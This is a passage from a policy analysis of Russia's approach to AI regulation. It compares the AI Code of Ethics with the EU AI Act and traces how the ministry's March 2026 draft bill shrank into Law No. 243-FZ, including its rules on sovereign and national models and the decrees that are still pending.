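The EU AI Act goes further than the code on unintentional bias. Hiring software trained on a company's past decisions might learn to mark down people with career gaps, and so unintentionally reject more mothers. The EU developer would have to look for that problem. The code's firm duty covers only intentional discrimination, and it only recommends looking for the unintentional kind. The code also exempts openly declared rules that treat groups of users differently, even when the groups are based on characteristics such as sex or age. It is unclear whether job applicants count as users.

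Russian job applicants also have legal protections besides the code. Labour law bans discrimination in hiring, and an employer needs an applicant's written consent before letting software alone make a legally significant decision. But neither rule requires developers to test their software, and an applicant who suspects bias would have to prove it without the records that the EU Act requires.

Most of the EU's advantage also depends on rules that are not yet in force. In December 2026 the high-risk duties for hiring software do not yet apply, while a Russian signatory has at least promised to follow the code. The EU does already ban inferring emotions at work, and the Commission's guidelines extend that ban to recruitment. A video interview system that scored candidates on how enthusiastic they looked would be illegal in the EU.

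### Who draws the contrast with the EU

Shadaev's view of the EU AI Act is as hard to document as his view of the code. Grigorenko did give his view, telling Vesti in his September interview that Europe had regulated AI quite strictly, that as a result "we do not see" AI development there, and that Europeans were now discussing deregulation.

Shadaev is right that deregulation is being discussed and that the high-risk rules are strict, but his claim about cause and effect is hard to defend. Europe does develop AI. The French company Mistral, for instance, builds large language models. Europe lags behind the United States and China, but it lagged before any of the Act's duties applied, and the strictest have yet to start. The prospect of regulation may have discouraged some investors in advance. But Russia fell behind without a general AI law, so the absence of one is not enough to produce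 a leading industry.

Neznamov and colleagues contrast the two more carefully, describing the EU Act as universal and the Russian model as a hybrid of law, ethics and technical standards. In September 2023, a strategy session chaired by Prime Minister Mishustin had endorsed a hybrid approach to make Russia a "comfortable jurisdiction" for developing safe AI. The description of Russia is fair, but the contrast is too sharp, because the EU also relies on technical standards and voluntary codes. It adds a duty to comply and an authority that can impose fines.

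Grigorenko himself gave a good reason for adding something of the kind when he said in the same interview that citizens need state guarantees that AI is safe, rules for using it and a way to challenge it when something goes wrong. Under the AI Code of Ethics, they have only an online form and the promise of a reply.

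## The ministry's own AI bill and the law of 2026

The digital ministry published its first AI bill on 18 March 2026. The bill would have given rights to people affected by automated decisions and imposed a long list of duties on companies. By the time Putin signed Law No. 243-FZ on 26 July, the bill had shrunk to a framework law that mainly supports developers.

### From a pause to a bill

The change of course became public on 6 February 2026, a year into the two-year pause on legislation, when Grigorenko's office said the government was drafting a law. According to Business Magazine, one motive was to bring agencies, businesses and professional associations to a common position, because various bodies were proposing AI rules that were often fragmented or contradictory. A government that disliked heavy rules also had good reason to write the main law itself if others were going to propose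 laws anyway.

Shadaev's own reasons are harder to establish. In 2024 he complained that digital rules were fragmented, which suggests a similar reason, but he was talking about the Digital Code. His fullest reported remarks on the AI law, from November 2026, are about how it should work and don't explain why the ministry had stopped waiting.

Grigorenko's office said the law would settle who is liable for AI errors, how to label AI-generated content and what counts as a Russian AI product. It also wanted courts to treat the use of AI in a crime as an aggravating circumstance. Businesses would face no compulsory rules except in critical infrastructure. The bill the ministry published less than six weeks later went well beyond that.

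### The March draft

The draft had 21 articles and covered AI in general, apart from defence, state security, law enforcement and emergency prevention. It divided responsibility among four roles, which Soloviova (2026), in *Draft Law on AI Technology Regulation*, defines. Suppose a laboratory trains a language model, a contractor runs a system built on it, a bank owns the chatbot that its customers see, and a customer asks about a loan. The laboratory is the developer, the contractor the operator, the bank the service owner and the customer the user. KKMP lists their duties, of which these are the main ones:

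| Role | Duties in the March draft |
|---|---|
| Developer | Make the model safe; respect other people's intellectual property |
| Operator | Test the system for illegal uses; record incidents; suspend it at once if it threatens life, health or property |
| Service owner | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, unless this is obvious; act to prevent illegal uses; label generated material |
| User | Follow the service's rules; leave its safety mechanisms alone |

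The first three would have been liable for an illegal result if they knew, or should have known, that it was possible. To escape liability, they would have had to prove that they had obeyed the law and taken "exhaustive" measures to prevent the result. This standard is demanding for a chatbot because nobody can predict everything it will produce. Officials could also have carried out unscheduled inspections of operators and issued binding orders.

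The draft would have required companies to tell people when an automated decision affected their rights. In cases chosen by the government, people could have refused AI and received the service another way. They could also have appealed against AI-based decisions by state bodies without first going to court. Grigorenko's government had therefore already drafted the means of challenging AI that he called for in September.

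Service owners had to mark AI-generated material with both a visible label and a machine-readable one. Platforms with more than 100,000 Russian users a day had to check for the labels and, if any were missing, either add them or delete the material. AI services with more than 500,000 daily users would have taken on the duties of an "organiser of information dissemination", which must store users' messages and give the security services access to them.

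In April one of Shadaev's deputies, Alexander Shoitov, called for filters on both the requests people send to AI systems and the answers they receive. The draft already required service owners to limit the creation of illegal material, which would be hard to do without checking answers. Filtering requests would also mean inspecting what people ask. Shoitov's proposal does not establish whether Shadaev agreed.

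The draft also created three favoured categories of model, called sovereign, national and trusted. Sovereign and national models had to be developed and trained entirely in Russia by Russians, on datasets that Russians had compiled there. That would have been a problem for Yandex, whose model builds on Alibaba's Qwen. Trusted models were those on a state register, which required developers to process data only in Russia, meet quality standards for the sector and satisfy the security requirements of the FSB and FSTEC, the agency for technical and export control. State information systems and important state-owned infrastructure could use only trusted models.

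The law would also have helped developers by giving selected data centres cheaper electricity, priority connection to the grid and tax relief. The whole law was to take effect on 1 September 2027, about six months after the government's two-year pause would have ended.

### The objections

Businesses objected, and the government had begun to give way by 21 May. National Capital's *Government Policy in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reported that a revised version let developers train models on any available dataset.

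The best-known objections became public a few days later, at a congress of the Association of Banks of Russia, so they cannot explain that first retreat. Nabiullina wanted the law to encourage Russian models, but warned that with detailed restrictions "everything will just come to a standstill here". Andrei Kostin, head of the state bank VTB, wanted "maximally liberal legislation". He said Russia was far behind the United States and China and should build on foreign work, joking that Chinese characters kept appearing in Russian products whatever their makers did. Interfax quoted Vladimir Verkhoshinsky, chief executive of Alfa-Bank, as saying "there is no need to regulate at this stage", and that regulation was in any case impossible.

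Of the three, only Verkhoshinsky objected to the bill's timing. Nabiullina and Kostin objected to its content, so a narrower bill could satisfy them. All three also had an institutional interest in the bill. Banks use AI heavily and would have had the duties of operators and service owners, while the Bank of Russia would have been one of the bodies setting quality standards for trusted models.

The Presidential Council for the Codification and Enhancement of Civil Legislation, which reviews bills that affect civil law, also criticised the original version, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026). Civil lawyers might worry, for example, that the draft protected an original work whether a person or an automated system had created it, while Russia's Civil Code recognises only people as authors. A bill that tried to settle copyright,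 liability and consumer rights together was bound to conflict with existing codes. This is a reason to pass a narrower or better-drafted law, but only a weak reason to have no law.

### The June revision

By 22 June the government had dropped the idea of banning foreign models and said it would not force businesses in general to switch to Russian ones, CNews reported. The bill now had 13 articles, and its new title referred to supporting AI development instead of state regulation. According to www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026), the bill also no longer included compulsory labelling, and it left liability for model output, copyright, and rules for data centres and cross-border models to later acts.

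The government's revision removed burdens from developers, but it also postponed one of the most useful forms of help. Cheap power and quick grid connections would have eased the shortage of computing capacity.

The bill reached the Duma on 25 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Bill on Supporting the Development of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2026), and deputies passed it at third reading on 8 July. Interfax's *Russian Federation Council approves law on developing AI technologies* (2026) reports that the upper house approved it on 17 July.

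Those dates are relevant to the argument that parliament is too slow for AI. Valentin Malykh, who runs the language-model centre at MWS AI, part of the mobile operator MTS, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta in October that new leading models now appear every week, while bills in the previous Duma took about half a year on average. This bill took 13 days, so the Duma can evidently move fast when the government wants it to. A law with real restrictions would probably have taken longer, since the drafters had removed the hardest parts of this one beforehand.

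### What the law requires

Law No. 243-FZ applies to large foundation models. *Artificial Intelligence Draft Law Passed by the State Duma* (Thotahewage and Tarasenko, 2026) lists the criteria, all of which a model must meet. It must match or exceed human results in intellectual tasks, learn from data, serve as a basis for other software, handle many different tasks and have at least one billion parameters, the numerical values that a model adjusts during training. GigaChat, YandexGPT, ChatGPT, Gemini and DeepSeek all meet this definition.

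One billion parameters is a low threshold, since OpenAI's GPT-2 already had 1.5 billion in 2019. The requirement that a model be general-purpose excludes more models than the size threshold does. A specialised program that reads X-rays would fall outside the law however dangerous its mistakes, even though Grigorenko's office had listed health care among the sensitive fields in February. The law selects models by size and versatility, which makes sense for supporting an industry but much less for preventing harm.

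The law distinguishes between the two favoured categories that the March draft had treated alike. A sovereign model must come entirely from a Russian developer, who must be able to reproduce the whole development process, including training. A national model may contain foreign components if they have an open licence. Both must store their data in Russian-owned data centres in Russia and pass a check against Russian law and "traditional spiritual and moral values". Interfax's *Russian president signs law on developing AI technologies* (2026) quotes Grigorenko as saying that the aim was to "give Russian AI its own color" and encourage its use in critical fields.

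Developers of these models can receive financial, property and other support, along with access to state data. They may also train on copyright works without permission if they obtained a copy legally or the work is openly available. That exception had supposedly been postponed in June. The March draft would have offered it to developers generally, but the final law limits it to developers of these models.

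The law firm Firm.One (2026) explains that, in return, these developers must take measures to keep the model secure, set rules for operating, updating and retiring it, and document its main parameters and limits. These duties don't apply to developers who never seek the status.

The government dropped mandatory labelling by users in June, so people may decide whether to label what they make. The labelling rules that start in March 2027 apply to model owners and platforms. Owners of large foundation models must make it possible to embed a warning in audio, video and images, and platforms with more than 500,000 Russian users a day must let people display one, as sl.legal's *Russia adopted its first AI law* (2026) explains. Because using the label is optional, someone who makes a fake video to deceive people will presumably leave it off.

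| | March draft | Law No. 243-FZ |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | AI in general, with exceptions such as defence | Large foundation models |
| National models | All development and training in Russia | Openly licensed foreign components allowed |
| Labelling | Compulsory | Optional for users; companies must provide the tools |
| Liability | Detailed rules on fault | Liability for breaking the law, but no specific penalties as of August 2026 |
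| Start | September 2027 | September 2026, with most duties from March 2027 |

The general provisions took effect on 1 September 2026. The rules on labelling, copyright and developers' duties follow on 1 March 2027, as does the government's power to decide where only sovereign or national models may be used. Systems that already use another large model on that date can keep it until 1 September 2032 if they process and store data in Russia. Systems launched later don't get this exemption, so hospitals and agencies that want a foreign model have a reason to install it before March.

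### What remains of the timing claim

The government broke its two-year promise about seven months early. But companies' main duties start two years and a few weeks after the announcement, so by that measure the government almost kept it.

Maxim Oreshkin, co-chair of the presidential AI commission, was still arguing for patience on 4 September 2026, three days after the law took effect. Prime reported him as saying that a country has to be ready for AI regulation because old approaches may not work on new technologies. His remark is consistent with Law No. 243-FZ only if "regulation" means restrictions. Russia was also hardly early to regulate AI by then. The Gaidar Institute's *Kirill Chernovol commented on the adoption of the AI law in Russia* (2026) cites an OECD count of more than 80 legal acts regulating AI.

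The law nevertheless weakens the strict form of the timing claim, because Russia defined AI, gave a ministry powers and set starting dates without obvious damage to its developers. It does not show whether early restrictions do harm, since the government removed most of them before the vote. Enacting the March draft would have provided more evidence on that question.

### Shadaev's case for compulsory Russian models

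The content claim held up better over the summer. In September RBC (2026) reported that the law did not yet restrict developers, although experts saw possible barriers ahead. On 26 November Shadaev took a similar view, saying that the registration procedure contains no excessive requirements and will encourage new products, according to the technology site SecurityLab (2026), which cited Interfax. This is about as close as he comes to the content claim. He treats excessive requirements as something to avoid and thinks his ministry has avoided them.

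But the ministry also wants to make sovereign and national models compulsory, with some exceptions, in education, health care, public administration and critical information infrastructure, meaning the computer systems that industries such as energy and banking depend on. Shadaev acknowledged that large companies resist this, much as they resisted Russian software. Free open models from abroad are available and sometimes better. He answered that Russian developers need customers and income before they can afford to improve. Two weeks earlier he had told the CNews FORUM that Russian models were not yet widely used for programming, CNews reported.

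This is an infant-industry argument, the old case for sheltering a young industry until it can compete. It differs from the case against premature regulation because it justifies state restrictions on customers for the developers' benefit. The usual objection is that a company with guaranteed customers has less reason to improve. Shadaev's partial answer was that, under the ministry's proposal, an organisation that uses a sovereign model could run an open foreign model beside it. He expects comparing the two on the same tasks to show where the Russian one falls short and push its developer to improve the software around it.

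That could work if officials publish the comparisons or let customers switch. If a hospital finds that the foreign model reads medical records better but must still pay for the Russian one, the Russian developer earns income without pressure to improve. Patients and pupils would be among those harmed if Russian models lagged behind foreign ones.

The government has not yet decided. At a strategy session with the prime minister, some participants wanted to allow only sovereign models, while others wanted organisations to remain free to install and retrain open ones. Even the ministry's milder version is in tension with the assurance in June that businesses would not have to migrate, because many operators of critical infrastructure are private companies.

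### Competition and foreign money

Reserved markets would also affect competition among Russian developers. Few companies can afford the computing power, electricity and data needed for a large model. Firm.One warns that state support and exclusive fields of use could lead the competition authority to treat sovereign and national developers as dominant. They would then face limits on refusing rivals access to data or offering them worse terms. Smaller developers might welcome such enforcement, but it would come after the law had helped to create the problem.

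The same firm points to a separate bill on strategic investment. As drafted in July, it would classify developing, introducing or selling AI technology as a strategic activity, so foreign investors would need official approval for deals. The bill might also cover companies that only use AI components. This could harm an industry short of capital more than any duty in Law No. 243-FZ.

More restrictive rules on AI itself may also return. In October experts published a draft law on the safe use of AI systems, with a register of trusted systems, a right to refuse AI in certain cases and human review of important decisions. Much of this resembles what the ministry proposed in March. Denis Astafyev, founder of the financial platform SharesPro, told Rossiyskaya Gazeta that such duties should depend on risk. He said monitoring and repeat checks make sense in medicine but would only add costs for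 a program that makes greeting cards. Risk is a better criterion than the law's parameter count, because it would cover the X-ray program and exempt a large model that writes birthday wishes.

### The decrees

How restrictive the law becomes depends largely on decrees that the government has yet to adopt. In August officials and technology companies discussed them at Digital Economy, an organisation that brings the two together. Rossiyskaya Gazeta reported that they considered giving sovereign or national status to a particular version of a model, with a simpler check for later versions. They also agreed to consider letting several accredited organisations assess whether models comply with the law and with traditional values. Chulpan Gossamova, who heads Digital Economy, said that the decrees would determine whether the law overburdened business.

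In October Tatyana Matveeva, a senior official in the presidential administration, said that the rules on values and on national and sovereign status were still being drafted. The ministry released its package for public comment on 27 November, and it was still in draft in early December. The main provisions are due to take effect on 1 March 2027.

Under the drafts, as the trade publication Sostav (2026) describes them, a developer would first have experts test whether the model complies with the law and fits Russia's "cultural context". The developer would then apply to the ministry, which would check the documents and pass them to the security agencies. A government commission would make the final decision on the advice of its AI subcommittee, and the ministry would enter approved models in a public register.

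Developers have to pass every step, so the process could be burdensome even if Shadaev may be right that no single step is excessive. The expert who warned Business FM of bureaucratic obstacles was referring to these combined requirements. The burden depends largely on how often developers must repeat the process. If every new version had to go through the full procedure, a company that updated its model every few months could spend much of the year waiting for approval. The simpler check discussed in August would largely solve this problem.

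Companies that build on foreign models face a further uncertainty. The drafts would require the developer of a national model to control its essential characteristics and be able to retrain it freely, including by changing what it does. A model built on Qwen might qualify, since an open licence can allow retraining, but that will depend on which characteristics count as essential. When officials set out criteria in August, CNews reported that many AI companies would not qualify.

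In exchange, the drafts would let developers use ready-made state datasets and request others that the catalogue lacks, but not personal data or legally protected secrets. Several testing bodies were under discussion at the August talks, but the ministry now proposes only one, the Institute for System Programming of the Russian Academy of Sciences. A backlog there would delay every developer seeking the status.
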